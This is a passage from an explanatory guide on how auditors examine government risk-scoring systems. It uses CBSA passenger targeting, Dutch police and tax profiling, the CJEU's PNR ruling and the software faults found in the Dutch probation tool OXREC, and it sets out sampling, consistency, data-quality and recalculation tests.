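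The analysis requires demographic data, which could itself encourage discrimination if misused. NSIRA therefore wanted a unit outside the targeting centre to do the analysis, so that officers would not see the data while choosing passengers. It also suggested that Canada could learn from the United Kingdom's Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect different groups and to obtain any relevant information they lack.

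### Police profiles on Dutch motorways

The Dutch auditors at the Algemene Rekenkamer concentrated on the controls around a whole system. Dutch police use iTrechter to search sensor data for signs of crime, and the auditors examined how one unit, the Flexible Intervention Team, uses it on motorways and other main roads. Cameras read the number plate of every passing vehicle, and iTrechter checks the data against several scenarios, which the Dutch call profiles. When a vehicle matches, officers decide from their own experience whether to follow it up. They must also observe other suspicious behaviour before they can use their police powers.

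The auditors checked 48 risks in four areas: governance and accountability, data and the model, privacy, and IT management. They concluded that the police controlled most of these risks well or partly. Much of this control came from steps taken before a profile goes live. Several police departments consider whether using sensors is lawful and suits the purpose, and a public prosecutor then weighs the ethical aspects and must approve the profile. The team also often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, and they correct errors quickly.

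No profile may run for more than a year. This is a stronger control than an annual review, under which an old scenario usually continues until somebody finds fault with it. When a profile expires, anyone who wants to keep it must justify it again. The prosecutor's approval also has an advantage over approval by CBSA's working-level committees, because the prosecutor does not work for the agency that wants to use the rule.

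An outside approver still depends on what the police put in the application. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament, all the profiles examined had a clear purpose, but in about half of them the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data or why a less intrusive approach would not do. Since no profile may run without approval, prosecutors had presumably accepted these applications too. The application form also had no question about whether the police were allowed to use the data for the profile's purpose.

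The police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment for iTrechter, although the law required one because the system processes personal data on a large scale and with possible risks. Such an assessment describes the privacy risks and the measures to reduce them. The Algemene Rekenkamer acknowledged that the police had reduced some of these risks by having a prosecutor approve each profile. But a prosecutor who considers one profile at a time may miss the combined effect of the profiles, as CBSA's reviewers may have done.

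The Dutch auditors separated direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination would mean using a protected characteristic such as ethnicity in the profile, and the police reduced this risk by giving objective reasons for the characteristics they used. Indirect discrimination comes from a neutral condition that affects one group more than others. For example, a profile for vans that cross the border before dawn might mostly flag migrant workers going to an early shift. In its answers to parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer said that the police had taken no measures against this risk, but according to the audit itself, the police try to tighten a profile when they notice that it wrongly affects a group. They are less likely to notice this if nobody keeps track of the results.

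The police generally did not track how many of iTrechter's hits officers had followed up, or how many of those had led to anything. The Flexible Intervention Team was an exception. It monitored its own profiles and changed them in light of experience. The police regard tools like iTrechter as very valuable at a time of growing threats and budget cuts. They may be right, but outside that team an auditor would have little evidence to check this against.

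The remaining problems were technical. The software was so old that iTrechter could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years. Because some components were old, the police also could not always show that normal security measures were in place. Having only a few administrators created risks in how they managed access rights.

The overall result is favourable, but it applies to one team's use of iTrechter, and the number of controlled risks shows little about how serious the others are. The areas with gaps included the need for the data, indirect discrimination and the results. These bear directly on whether a profile is justified, so good backups do not make up for the gaps.

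Some critics would object to a profile even if it were perfectly documented. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie, the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, argued that profiling is a normative choice as well as a technical one, with major consequences for individuals. It called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. An internal auditor cannot settle this dispute, because it is about whether the state should profile people at all. The auditor can report whether a profile meets the conditions set by law and by the agency, but should not present that as proof that the conditions are adequate.

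### Secrecy and rare threats

Agencies keep their scenarios secret because a smuggler who knows the conditions can avoid them. CBSA did not use this as a defence in its published replies, but the public version of the review has many deletions. The deleted material includes the number of active scenarios, the steps for developing one, the number of scenarios that use indicators related to nationality, age or sex, and most of the examples.

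NSIRA could carry out its review despite the secrecy because it had access to the supporting documents. But the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking the reviewers' judgement, and passengers cannot dispute an indicator they have never heard of. How much needs to be secret is also debatable. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the number of national security scenarios in 2017, so a total is not always too sensitive to release. An agency could probably also publish how many scenarios passed their last review without helping anyone evade them.

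Scenarios for rare but grave threats are harder to assess because there may be few or no past cases. NSIRA noted that a scenario with few or no results is not necessarily bad if the threat is unlikely but would do great harm. CBSA did not make this argument in its replies.

Suppose one traveller in a million is a terrorist, and a scenario selects 200 people a year, of whom one in 1,000 is a terrorist on average. That scenario is a thousand times better than random selection. Yet even if officers examined everyone it selected and never made a mistake, there would be a 67 percent chance of finding no terrorist in two years. Officers using a worthless scenario would almost certainly find none either, so two years without a result would barely help an auditor distinguish the two scenarios.

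The auditor must then rely more on the rest of the file. NSIRA accepted that reliable intelligence, such as a partner agency's information about the routes a particular group uses, can support a scenario without past seizures. The file should show where the intelligence came from, how old it is and which indicators it supports. It should also estimate how likely the threat is and how much harm it could do, because otherwise the agency could excuse any scenario that never finds anything by calling the threat rare. Eleven of the 12 Canadian files lacked that information.

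## How do auditors examine officers' discretion and recorded reasons?

A scenario with a perfect file can still lead to a poor referral, because an officer decides what happens to each match. In some programmes, officers also pick cases without any scenario. Auditors can't inspect an officer's thinking the way they can inspect a rule, so they rely on the reasons officers recorded at the time and on how differently officers treat similar cases.

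### Picking, clearing and referring

Picking a case, clearing it and referring it are separate decisions. Each needs its own record because the officer knows more at the end of the review than at the start.

The match log shows why a scenario selected a case, but only the officer can explain a manual selection. When officers choose which of a system's hits to follow up, as Dutch police do with iTrechter, only they can explain the choice. A clearance needs a recorded reason because a wrong clearance rarely comes to light later. Referrals have the greatest consequences for the person concerned and are usually the best documented.

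If the agency documents only the referral, an auditor may mistake that note for an explanation of the whole case. Suppose an officer picks a man from a passenger list solely because of his nationality. A database search then shows that customs fined him two years ago for a false declaration, and the officer refers him, giving the fine as the reason. The note is accurate, and the fine may be a good reason to examine him, but the officer did not know about it when picking him. The officer may also have picked nine other men because of their nationality, found nothing and cleared them without writing a note. An auditor who reads the referrals will see one sensible decision and will not learn that the officer checked the other nine men.

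To keep officers from basing their recorded reasons on what they find in a search, the agency can make them save a reason before the search tools open and store any later change as a new entry. The auditor can then compare the time of each reason with the time of the first database query. If the officer saved the reason 20 minutes after that query, the reason is weak evidence of why the officer picked the case.

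### Passengers picked by hand

CBSA calls its manual method Flight List Targeting. Officers look through the day's arrivals for a flight they consider more likely to carry offenders, then choose passengers from the details on its list. NSIRA says they use a personal "mental model" of a high-risk flight or passenger, built from intelligence and past trends. This lets an officer act on new intelligence before anyone has written a scenario, but it means the auditor has no written rule to examine.

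NSIRA could not verify that all these manual selections complied with the Customs Act or with the stricter regulations on reservation data. The targeting centre's notebook policy required officers to "record all information about the officers' activities", but its procedures did not specify which steps to document or what to write about each one. The guidelines and the electronic referral form did not require precise details of the suspected offence either. The reasons were therefore missing largely because the procedures were inadequate, so telling individual officers to write better notes would not have fixed the problem.

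The reviewers examined 59 referrals that had begun with a manual selection and tried to infer what offence the officer had suspected. All 59 cited the immigration act or the Customs Act, but those laws cover everything from a missing document to human trafficking. In 29 of the referrals, the reviewers could clearly infer the suspected offence and establish that CBSA may use reservation data for it. The other 30 may also have been lawful, but the reviewers could not tell from the record.

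Most of the notes contained information about the particular passenger that reasonably supported the referral. But the officers had found this information through research they did after picking the passenger, and it was often unclear why the details on the passenger list had suggested a risk. The suspected offence could also have changed during the research.

Only 15 percent of selected passengers were referred in 2019–20, so most selections produced no referral for auditors to read. NSIRA did not break this figure down by manual and automated selection.

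The missing 85 percent of selections may differ from the 15 percent that officers refer. Suppose officers select 1,000 passengers, 200 of them on weak grounds. After research, they refer five of those 200 and 145 of the other 800, a total of 150, or 15 percent of selections. Weak selections are 20 percent of all selections but only about 3 percent of referrals. An auditor who reads 59 referrals at random will find about two weak selections and may conclude that officers choose well.

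### What 59 files can prove

If an auditor draws 59 files at random and finds an adequate reason in every one, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of all the files lack one. If 5 percent did, the chance of drawing 59 good files in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 percent. The failure rate could still be 4 percent, which in a programme with 60,000 files would leave 2,400 without an adequate reason.

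When some files pass and others fail, the auditor can estimate a range. Twenty-nine out of 59 is 49 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one random sample to another, is the square root of 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 59, or about 6.5 percentage points. The 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 36 to 62 percent. Halving its width would take four times as many files.

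Both calculations assume a random sample, and NSIRA does not describe its sample as random. All the referrals also came from January to March 2021, during the pandemic. The calculations therefore do not establish that between 36 and 62 percent of all manual referrals were clear. The 30 unclear referrals still show that CBSA could not rely on its records to prove a permitted purpose.

Auditors should sample clearances and referrals separately, because a single sample of 59 from the programme above would contain only about nine referrals. They must then weight each group's result by its share of all cases. Suppose 12 of 59 clearances and three of 59 referrals lack a reason for the original selection. Pooling the two samples gives a failure rate of 13 percent, but clearances make up 85 percent of the cases, so the estimate for the whole programme is 18 percent.

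The auditor has to define what counts as a failure before opening the files. An officer may record no reason, a reason that does not support the decision, or a reason that turns out to be false. These are different problems, and a manager cannot tell what to fix from a single failure rate that combines them.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

European courts have considered what human review must involve. In 2016 the EU adopted a directive on using airline reservation data against terrorism and serious crime. Each country has a passenger information unit that compares the data with databases and pre-set criteria, much as CBSA does with scenarios. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In CJEU (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

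Under the ruling, staff must individually review every match to remove false positives and exclude discriminatory results. Each country must give them clear rules and objective criteria for the review, so that practice within the unit is uniform. The unit must document both the human review and the automated processing, so that others can check whether they were lawful. The authorities that receive a match must take account of the human result and prefer it to the automated one if the two conflict.

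The reviewer must also stop a match unless there is something that could support a reasonable suspicion. Under CBSA's "negate" test, by contrast, a reasonable suspicion might not arise until the examination. The EU ruling does not bind CBSA, but an auditor of a European unit would have to fail a referral if the officer's only stated reason was that they could not rule out the risk.

The individual review must also limit the system to terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel, according to *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a page on the ruling from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). A reviewer can't do this without knowing which offence is at issue, and the Canadian reviewers could not establish the offence in 30 of their 59 referrals.

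Under the CJEU's ruling, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work, including those for the human review, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure, but a judge must be able to examine them along with all the grounds and evidence. The ruling also excludes self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human intervention. The court reasoned that the opacity of such systems might make it impossible to know why they produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless.

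According to FRA, the court also barred countries from keeping everyone's reservation data for five years when neither the automated assessment nor later checks have revealed a risk. This makes clearances harder to audit, because the passenger data behind them may be deleted before the audit. Internal auditors can deal with this by sampling clearances every few months and keeping their conclusions without the passengers' names.

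The Dutch tax administration used a risk model called "OB Negatief" to choose VAT returns for checking, and a company challenged being selected. According to VATupdate's *Court upholds VAT assessments and lawfulness of risk selection model* (2026), the District Court of The Hague found the use of the model lawful, citing a sufficient legal basis and human oversight. The court upheld additional assessments for 2018 to 2022, along with penalties, because the audit files sufficiently supported the corrections. It also rejected the company's complaints about discrimination and, according to another VATupdate summary, about a lack of transparency.

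The Dutch tax administration argued in court that its OB Negatief model only preselects returns for a person to review and uses only ordinary business data, according to VATupdate's account of the ruling. Similarly, the Dutch data protection authority's 2024 advice allows an agency to make automated risk selections without a specific legal basis if any consequences follow only after "meaningful" human intervention and the agency meets other conditions, according to Tweede Kamer (2025), a Dutch parliamentary paper. However, the tax administration had temporarily switched the model off in January 2021 because it might not have complied with EU data protection law, the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) told parliament.

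The Dutch ruling helps an agency defend its use of a model, but an auditor should not treat it as evidence that human review works throughout the programme. The court decided one company's appeal against its assessments. Companies that an inspector selected for a poor reason and then cleared have no assessment to appeal, so a judge is unlikely to see their files.

### A reason that someone else can check

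A useful record contains claims that another person could check and find false. The table shows hypothetical entries for two passengers, A and B, whom an officer picks from the same flight for the same reason.

| Decision | Useless entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A and B | "High-risk flight, suspicious booking" | "09:10. Suspected cocaine smuggling. Paid cash the day before departure, staying two days. Bulletin 14: true of 19 of 31 couriers caught on this route and 2 percent of other passengers." |
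| Clear A | "Risk negated" | "09:35. Marine engineer, listed on employer's website. Eight similar trips since 2023, examined twice, nothing found. No match in seizure or police databases." |
| Refer B | "Unable to negate risk" | "09:50. Booking has same phone number as courier caught in January. No earlier trips. Against: hotel booked for both nights. Search luggage for drugs." |

An auditor can look up the booking, the phone number and Bulletin 14. If the bulletin concerns another route, the auditor records a finding. No evidence could contradict the recorded reason "suspicious booking", so an auditor who accepts it has checked only that the officer filled in the box.

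The entry for B includes a fact in the passenger's favour. The CJEU requires pre-set criteria to take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and auditors can reasonably expect the same of an officer's notes. The entry also names the suspected offence, so if examiners find undeclared cheese in B's luggage, the agency can record the find without treating it as proof that the officer was right about the cocaine.

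Even a good record shows only the reason an officer was prepared to give. An officer who picks people by nationality can still write that they paid cash. To test the stated reason, the auditor can look for everyone on the same flight who fits it. If 12 passengers paid cash the day before and planned to stay two days, and the officer picked only the three from one country, the stated reason does not explain the choice. There may be an innocent explanation, so the auditor can ask the officer why the other nine were not picked.

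### Whether officers decide alike

An auditor can test consistency by giving the same file to two officers who don't know each other's decisions or what happened in the original case. The file should contain only what was available when the original decision was made, because an officer who knows about a later seizure will find the passenger suspicious.

Suppose two officers review 200 files. Each refers 30, and they agree on 12 of those. They also both clear 152, so they agree on 164 files, or 82 percent. Two officers who each referred 15 percent of files at random would agree about 74.5 percent of the time, mostly because both would clear most files. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.82 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Between them, the officers would refer 48 different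 passengers but agree on only a quarter of them, so whether the rest faced an examination would depend on which officer was on duty.

Officers who share a stereotype will agree with each other, so agreement does not show that their decisions are correct. Low agreement is more informative because it suggests that the agency's criteria leave too much to individual judgement. A European passenger information unit would also struggle to reconcile low agreement with the uniform practice that the CJEU requires.

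Auditors can compare officers' referral rates with little extra work, because the agency already has the data. Suppose officers refer 15 percent of flags on average and each handles 300. The average officer will refer 45, but if all officers apply the same standard, chance will still spread about 95 percent of them between 33 and 57. An officer who refers 52 is therefore unremarkable, while one who refers 80 needs a closer look. In a team of 40, about two officers will fall outside the range by chance, so an unusual rate is a reason to read files but does not by itself show wrongdoing.

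Comparing officers' referral rates is fair only if the officers receive similar cases. The night shift may handle flights from different regions, and a specialist may get the most serious flags. The auditor can compare officers within the same shift and scenario, or ask the agency to assign some flags at random for a few weeks. Comparing the start of a shift with its end may also reveal fatigue or pressure to clear a backlog. Managers should not turn the average referral rate into a target, because officers could meet it by referring people they would otherwise have cleared, and the auditor would lose a useful warning sign.

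Supervisors' checks are another source of evidence, but the auditor has to find out what the supervisors looked at. In CBSA's marine programme, for example, supervisors had no definition of high risk to check against. An auditor can review a sample of files that supervisors passed, without seeing their conclusions, and count how many should have passed.

### CBSA's audit of its officers' notes

CBSA's *Audit of notetaking* looked at how supervisors check the written records of officers at airports, land crossings and other ports of entry. These officers' work includes examining travellers referred by the targeting centre, but the audit does not cover the targeting officers themselves. Since 2020, a revised policy has required port officers to record incidents, enforcement actions and notable observations, including the reasons for their decisions. The policy lists 22 kinds of event that always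 require notes.

A superintendent must review each officer's notebook twice a year, reading at least three entries and completing a ten-question checklist. The auditors sampled 12 ports, and 11 were doing the reviews. But about 58 percent of the checklists they tested contained inconsistencies or errors, such as missing signatures or missing dates for the entries reviewed. The auditors chose the ports by judgement, to cover every region and a variety of operations, so these figures do not give a national rate.

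The design of the checklist was a more serious problem. Most of its questions concern matters such as legibility, professional language and crossed-out blank pages. One asks whether the officer noted all the "indicators or grounds" behind a decision, which is close to what an auditor of risk scoring wants to know. But the superintendent often answers it many months later and may not realise that something important is missing. The form also requires a single yes or no for all three entries and has no option for questions that do not apply. When a question did not apply, some reviewers answered no, some answered yes and others wrote "N/A".

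The reviews also start from existing notes, so they miss events that an officer failed to record. To find those events, a reviewer has to take a list of seizures, arrests or referrals from another system and look for the matching notes. For targeting, the auditor should likewise start from the log of passengers whose details officers opened, not from the completed reason records.

Superintendents were also supposed to make informal spot checks, but these checks were rare and the policy did not direct them towards high-risk events. Headquarters was responsible for monitoring results nationally but had not been asking for the data. Programme staff often heard about poor notes only after a case had gone to court. Two regions, Pacific and Northern Ontario, did collect and analyse their results, so the task was feasible.

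CBSA's auditors assessed the oversight and storage of officers' notes, and did not report what share of the notes adequately explained a decision. They found that most frontline officers thought their notes were good enough, while senior managers and earlier auditors did not. This disagreement may explain some of the weak notes. Some officers regarded the notebook as a personal memory aid, and had little reason to write for someone else who might need to understand the decision years later.

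### The cost of recording reasons

Officers could reasonably object that writing reasons leaves less time for assessing cases, and that anyone who does it hundreds of times will start pasting in stock phrases. CBSA's auditors found that competing priorities and duplicated recording were among the factors affecting notes. Many officers and superintendents also worried that excessive oversight could suggest a lack of trust or discourage notetaking.

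Officers in the auditors' feedback sessions generally did not object to oversight of their notes. Of 74 responses about how much oversight the notes received, 45 percent were "enough", 39 percent "not enough" and 16 percent "too much". When asked how they felt about the oversight, officers chose "it takes too much time" in 8 of 100 responses. These figures are weak evidence, because some regions picked the participants and the questions were about the checking of notes, not the time needed to write them.

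The time needed to record reasons depends on how much the agency asks officers to write. CBSA's national security scenarios matched about 164 travellers a day in 2016–17. If each reason took two minutes to record, explaining every decision to clear or refer these travellers would take about five and a half hours a day. NSIRA later put the staff of the whole air programme at 92 full-time equivalents, so this would be manageable. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 55 hours a day, and the objection would be strong.

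Software can save time by automatically recording the data on screen, the scenario version and the queries, so the officer only has to write a sentence or two about why those facts matter. The agency could also require a fuller explanation for every referral and for a random 5 percent of clearances. It should choose the 5 percent only after the officer has decided, or officers will take more care with the cases they know someone will read.

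Stock phrases are easy to count but harder to interpret, since the same reason can properly apply to two passengers. As one test, an auditor can remove the identifying details from an entry and ask a colleague which of five case files it belongs to. A colleague who guesses will be right about ten times in 50. If the colleague does little better than that, the entries contain almost nothing about the individual cases.

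Some repeated reasons will be specific, true and supported by evidence. If officers keep picking passengers by hand for the same good reason, the agency should consider turning it into a scenario. The reason would then have an author, an approval and an expiry date, and officers would no longer need to type it out each time.

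## How do auditors check the input data and the calculation?

Auditors test the input data and then recalculate the scores. They look for mistakes that can make a referral wrong even when the officer recorded a careful, honest reason for it, such as another person's conviction in the file or a score that the software added up incorrectly. Officers rarely have the time or access to discover these mistakes.

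### Testing the data

Auditors should first check that the input data is complete, because a system cannot flag a case it never received. Suppose carriers send a customs agency 10,000 cargo notices in a week and the risk system loads 9,940. The other 60 get no score, and no officer will see them. Comparing the totals would reveal this loss, but the totals would match if the system dropped 60 notices and loaded another 60 twice. Auditors should therefore match individual notices by reference number and check whether the missing ones come from one carrier or one day.

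To test accuracy, the auditor samples records and compares each field with its source, such as the carrier's original message or a court's judgment. A match shows only that the agency copied the source correctly. If a shipper declares cocaine as tiles, the agency's record will still match the declaration. To learn how often declarations are false, the auditor needs the results of physical examinations, preferably of containers picked at random.

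A record that was accurate when it was entered can be out of date by the time the system uses it. Suppose a court cancels an importer's fine in March, but the customs database doesn't show the cancellation until June. When the risk system scores a shipment in May, it still counts the fine against the importer. An auditor who checks the database in July will find it correct and miss the problem. To test whether the data were current, auditors need a copy of the data as they stood when the system calculated the score.

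Coding is consistent when a value means the same thing wherever it appears. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a 2026 report by the Dutch justice and security inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes inconsistent coding in OXREC, a score that Dutch probation staff use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The data used to develop the model count people as employed if they have at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch staff also count volunteers and people who care for their children. Definitions differ for 11 of the 13 characteristics that staff enter. Because the model's weights depend on the original definitions, staff can answer every question truthfully and still get a wrong score.

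The same label can also stand for different levels of risk. On OXREC, "high" risk starts at 50 percent for any new offence and 30 percent for a violent one. On STATIC-99R, which probation staff use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, "high" risk starts at 19.6 percent, and the software does not show staff the percentage. The different cut-offs may be justified, but anyone who compares only the labels could misjudge which risk is greater.

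Linking errors occur when the system attaches a record to the wrong person or fails to attach it to the right one. Suppose an agency compares a million travellers with a list of people whom customs has fined, using names and dates of birth. A thousand of the travellers are on the list, and the system correctly links 900 of them. It also wrongly links one in 2,000 of the others, which produces about 500 false links. Of the roughly 1,400 travellers linked to a fine, more than a third would then be linked to someone else's. The auditor should check a sample of links against another identifier, such as a passport number, and also search for near matches that the system left unlinked.

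### When a blank counts as a risk

Last, auditors test how the system treats missing values. In the invented customs score, port P adds 40 points, an importer less than six months old adds 30, and the threshold is 60. Suppose the programmers also made the system treat an importer with no registration date as new. A container from port P whose importer registered eight years ago should score 40, but if the carrier leaves out the date, it scores 70 and the system flags it.

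Suppose that carriers A and B each bring in 500 such containers a year, and that 1 percent hold contraband, whether or not the date is missing. Carrier A omits the date from 20 percent of its notices and carrier B from 2 percent, so the system flags 100 of A's containers and ten of B's. On average, about one of the 110 holds contraband, which is no better than random selection. Carrier A's customers are ten times as likely to come under review because their carrier omits the date more often. The officer may also struggle to clear the flagged containers, as CBSA's marine officers found with incomplete cargo data.

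But if a missing date adds no points, a smuggler who knows this has a reason to leave the date out. Blanks may sometimes predict violations, and an agency can reasonably score them if it has the same evidence it would need for any other indicator. The auditor can ask for the hit rates among randomly examined cases with and without the blank. Without such evidence, the agency could warn the officer separately that data are missing and calculate the score once the carrier supplies them.

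The auditor also has to find out how the system stores a blank field. Some software turns an empty date into 1 January 1900, which would make the importer look more than a century old.

### Recalculating the score

Even with perfect data, the software may calculate the wrong score. Auditors check for this by reperformance, which has five steps:

1. **Obtain the specification.** The auditor needs the approved inputs, weights, formulas, rounding rules and thresholds for the period under audit. For a published model, the scientific papers are part of the specification.
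2. **Recode it independently.** The auditor writes a new program without consulting the agency's code, because anyone who copies the code will also copy its mistakes.
3. **Run the same cases.** Real cases show how many people an error affected. Invented cases can cover rare combinations and values on either side of a threshold.
4. **Compare the outputs.** This includes the raw scores, because a right and a wrong score can fall in the same category.
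5. **Trace each difference.** The auditor changes one input at a time until the cause is clear, corrects it and runs all the cases again in case it was hiding another error.

Suppose a container of furniture arrives from port P on 30 August and its importer registered on 1 March. The auditor's program calculates 70 points, but the agency's system gave 40 and did not flag the container. By changing the registration date, the auditor finds that the agency's programmers had written "less than six months" as "less than 180 days". The importer registered 182 days before the container arrived, which is less than six calendar months.

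Matching outputs show that the software follows its specification, but the specification may be poor. A program that correctly awards 25 points for tiles will pass this check even if tiles have nothing to do with smuggling.

### Three faults in OXREC

The three Dutch probation organisations used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, when advising prosecutors and judges. A staff member answers questions on topics such as age, previous violence, work and drug use. The software then calculates the chance of reoffending within one and two years and assigns a category of low, medium or high, and the staff member makes the final assessment. Like border officers, OXREC's users rely on a calculation they do not see, although OXREC does not select cases for examination.

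The inspectors at Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid read the source code, the design documents and the version history, and compared the software with the published model. They found three faults that had been there since the probation service introduced OXREC in 2018:

- The software used the formula for detainees on people who had not been in detention, and the other way round. This made the scores too low for detainees and too high for everyone else.
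- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been in detention.
- For general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512, although the published weight is 0.571.

OXREC is a Cox model, in which each weight multiplies the estimated rate of reoffending. The published weight for drug problems multiplies the rate by about 1.77, and the weight in the software multiplies it by about 1.67. The software's lower weight would reduce the estimated rate for a person with drug problems by about 6 percent, which matters most for people close to the boundary between two risk categories.

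The two faults about detention partly cancelled each other out:

| Time in detention | Correct formula | Formula the software used | Formula if the service repaired only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Non-detainee | Detainee | Non-detainee |
| Less than six months | Detainee | Detainee | Non-detainee |
| Six months or more | Detainee | Non-detainee | Detainee |

Short-term detainees got the correct formula by chance. Fixing only the swap would have corrected the formula for the other two groups but made short-term detainees' scores too low.

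### What the 21 percent measures

To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once according to the published studies and once as the probation service's software did.

| Result | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
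| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

For general reoffending, about 21 percent of the combinations fell in the wrong category, usually too low. The calculated risk percentage was never exactly right, and some errors exceeded 15 percentage points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because the formulas for detainees and non-detainees differ less.

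Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that the service may have misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice. The inspectors' figure is 21 percent of simulated combinations of answers rather than of actual advice, and it counts each combination once, however rare it is. Half of the simulated people are therefore women and, if the inspectors varied serious mental illness in the same way, half have a condition such as psychosis. The service's real clients probably differ from this, so the true share could be well above or below 21 percent. The direction of the errors is also uncertain, because the swap made scores too high for people who had not been in detention, and such people may be more common among real clients than in the simulation.

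The 21 percent also includes the effect of two characteristics that the Dutch version leaves out, so correcting the three software faults would not remove all of these errors. However, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's reply to parliament, attributes the whole figure to faults in the software.

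### Old Swedish data and two missing questions

The University of Oxford developed OXREC from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service uses it on prisoners, convicted people who are not in prison, and suspects who have not been convicted.

Before the service adopted OXREC, the developer tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. OXREC's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, so it was worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in the Netherlands.

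OXREC also greatly overestimated how many Dutch people would reoffend. The developer corrected this by lowering everyone's risk by the same factor, which fixes the average but not errors in the differences between people. Suppose the model predicts 40 percent for two groups of equal size, but 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other reoffend. Lowering both predictions to 30 percent makes the average correct but leaves the prediction for each group wrong.

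The original OXREC model included migration background and serious mental illness. The probation service dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. Everyone now gets 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of Swedish prisoners who had one. The Dutch test data contained nothing on serious mental illness, and OXREC treats everyone as free of it. Staff cannot enter a psychosis even when they know about it, so people with such an illness get a score that is too low.

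According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, such a constant is normal when estimating the risk of a whole population, but it produces errors for individuals. A developer who removes a characteristic should recalculate all the other weights, because the weights were all estimated together. The probation service could have had the weights recalculated with the Dutch test data or with the data it had collected since 2018.

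A model based on old foreign data may still be useful. An AUC of 0.68 is better than chance, and the probation service cites research suggesting that professionals judge risk better with such a tool than without one. But the Dutch test took place before the service started using its own software, so it could not reveal the faults in that software.

### Two possible stand-ins for migration background

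OXREC still uses a neighbourhood score and a person's income level. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background make up a large share of residents in some areas. According to a Tweede Kamer paper, the minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, which research had linked to reoffending. That reply does not settle the matter, because a neighbourhood score can measure poverty and still affect one ethnic group more than others.

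The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its framework, an agency may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the model, there is no reasonable alternative and the benefits outweigh the harm. The inspectors found that the probation service had not met these conditions and concluded that its current use of the variables was unlawful. In its more cautious reply, the government accepted that the variables might lead to indirect discrimination and promised further research.

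The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score on the grounds that it changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Such a small effect makes discrimination through the score less serious, but also weakens the case for keeping the score. Nobody had tested the effect of dropping income.

An auditor could ask the developer to retrain the model without each variable in turn and compare its AUC and calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual reoffending) with those of the original. If the model predicts about as well without a variable, the agency will find it hard to justify using that variable. The auditor would also need to know how removing it affects people with and without a migration background. That requires data on migration background, which a separate unit could hold, as NSIRA proposed for CBSA's scenarios.

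### Why seven years of human review missed the faults

Staff members see one case at a time, so they are unlikely to notice a small error in a risk score. Suppose OXREC gives a man a 34 percent chance of reoffending when the correct figure is 39 percent. Whether or not he reoffends, the result is consistent with both figures. A staff member would need the two-year outcomes of roughly 700 such people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and probation staff often do not know whether a particular client has reoffended.

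The software also did not show staff how much each answer contributed to the score, so they could not have spotted the wrong weight for drug problems. Their trainers told them that OXREC was reliable, so a staff member who disagreed with a score would have had little reason to suspect the software.

A tester could have found the swap much faster than any number of reviewers. The formulas and weights were public, and calculating the score by hand for one person who had spent a year in detention would almost certainly have given a different percentage from the software's. But the service ran too few software tests to catch the faults. No single person or body was responsible for maintaining the tool, and knowledge about it was scattered across the three organisations.

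The software for the three tools that staff use for sexual offences had no coding faults, but it left out a calculation. The manuals require a combined score when staff use more than one of the tools. The software does not produce this score, so staff may combine the results incorrectly. An auditor who recalculated only the scores on the screen would miss this, so auditors need to check the software against everything the specification requires.

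### The pause

The inspectors warned the probation organisations about OXREC in July 2025. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says the service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn, but staff continued to use the score until the pause on 12 February 2026. The ministry mentions a few other changes without listing them, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the treatment of short-term detainees. If it did not, the repair would have made these detainees' scores too low until the pause.

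In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the state secretary explained the delay by saying that a responsible pause required new working arrangements for many staff, which took time to prepare. That is a fair point about the advice, but an auditor could still ask whether judges who received OXREC scores during those months knew about the faults.

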